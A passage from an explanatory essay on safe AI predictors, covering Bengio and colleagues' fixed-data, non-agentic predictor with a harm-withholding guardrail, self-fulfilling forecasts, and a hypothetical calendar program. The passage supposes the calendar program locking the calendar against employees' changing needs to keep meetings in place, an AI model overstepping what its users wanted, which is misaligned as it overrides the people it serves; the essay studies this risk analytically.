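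This approach depends on preferences that designers can find and change, such as those specified explicitly in an active inference agent. Language models have no explicit list of preferences, and developers can only influence their behaviour through training, so the approach is much harder to apply to the coding agents now in use.

Bengio and colleagues take the opposite approach and try to build a predictor that gains nothing from the effects of its predictions. Their training data separates facts from things that people have said, so a document in which someone threatens a rival serves as evidence about that person rather than as an example to imitate. The data stays fixed, and the effects of the predictor's answers never influence its training or the choice between versions. The website that announced every concert as a sell-out gained only because its score included its own effect on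 sales, which would earn a predictor trained this way no credit.

A predictor with no stake in the outcome could still change the world through its forecasts. A forecast that a bank will fail may come true because people believe it, and so may a forecast that the bank will survive. If either would come true once announced, accuracy alone can't determine which to choose. Bengio and colleagues add a guardrail that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of specified harms too much. This could block the forecast of failure if the designers had listed a bank run among those harms.

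They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because harm on the scale they consider would require many coordinated errors that training does not reward. They state what preparing the data must achieve but give no finished method for doing it. Commercial practice would also make the fixed-data condition hard to meet, because companies retrain their systems on recent conversations and keep the versions that customers like. The guarantee also covers only the predictor. If the office put the predictor inside a calendar program, the program could use its accurate forecasts to work out that locking the calendar would succeed, and the outcome would again depend on the preferences the designers gave the program.

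Whatever its preferences, the program also has to remain able to learn. If it estimated probabilities by counting past observations, as the maze agent does, a long record of meetings that stayed put would make it slow to notice that several employees had had children and needed different times. Until then, it would treat most of the new moves as random exceptions to a rule it was confident about. In the table, a program that treats moves as random and prefers only that meetings stay put does best by locking the calendar. A program that gradually discounted old observations would notice the change sooner and still have a reason to investigate the cause.
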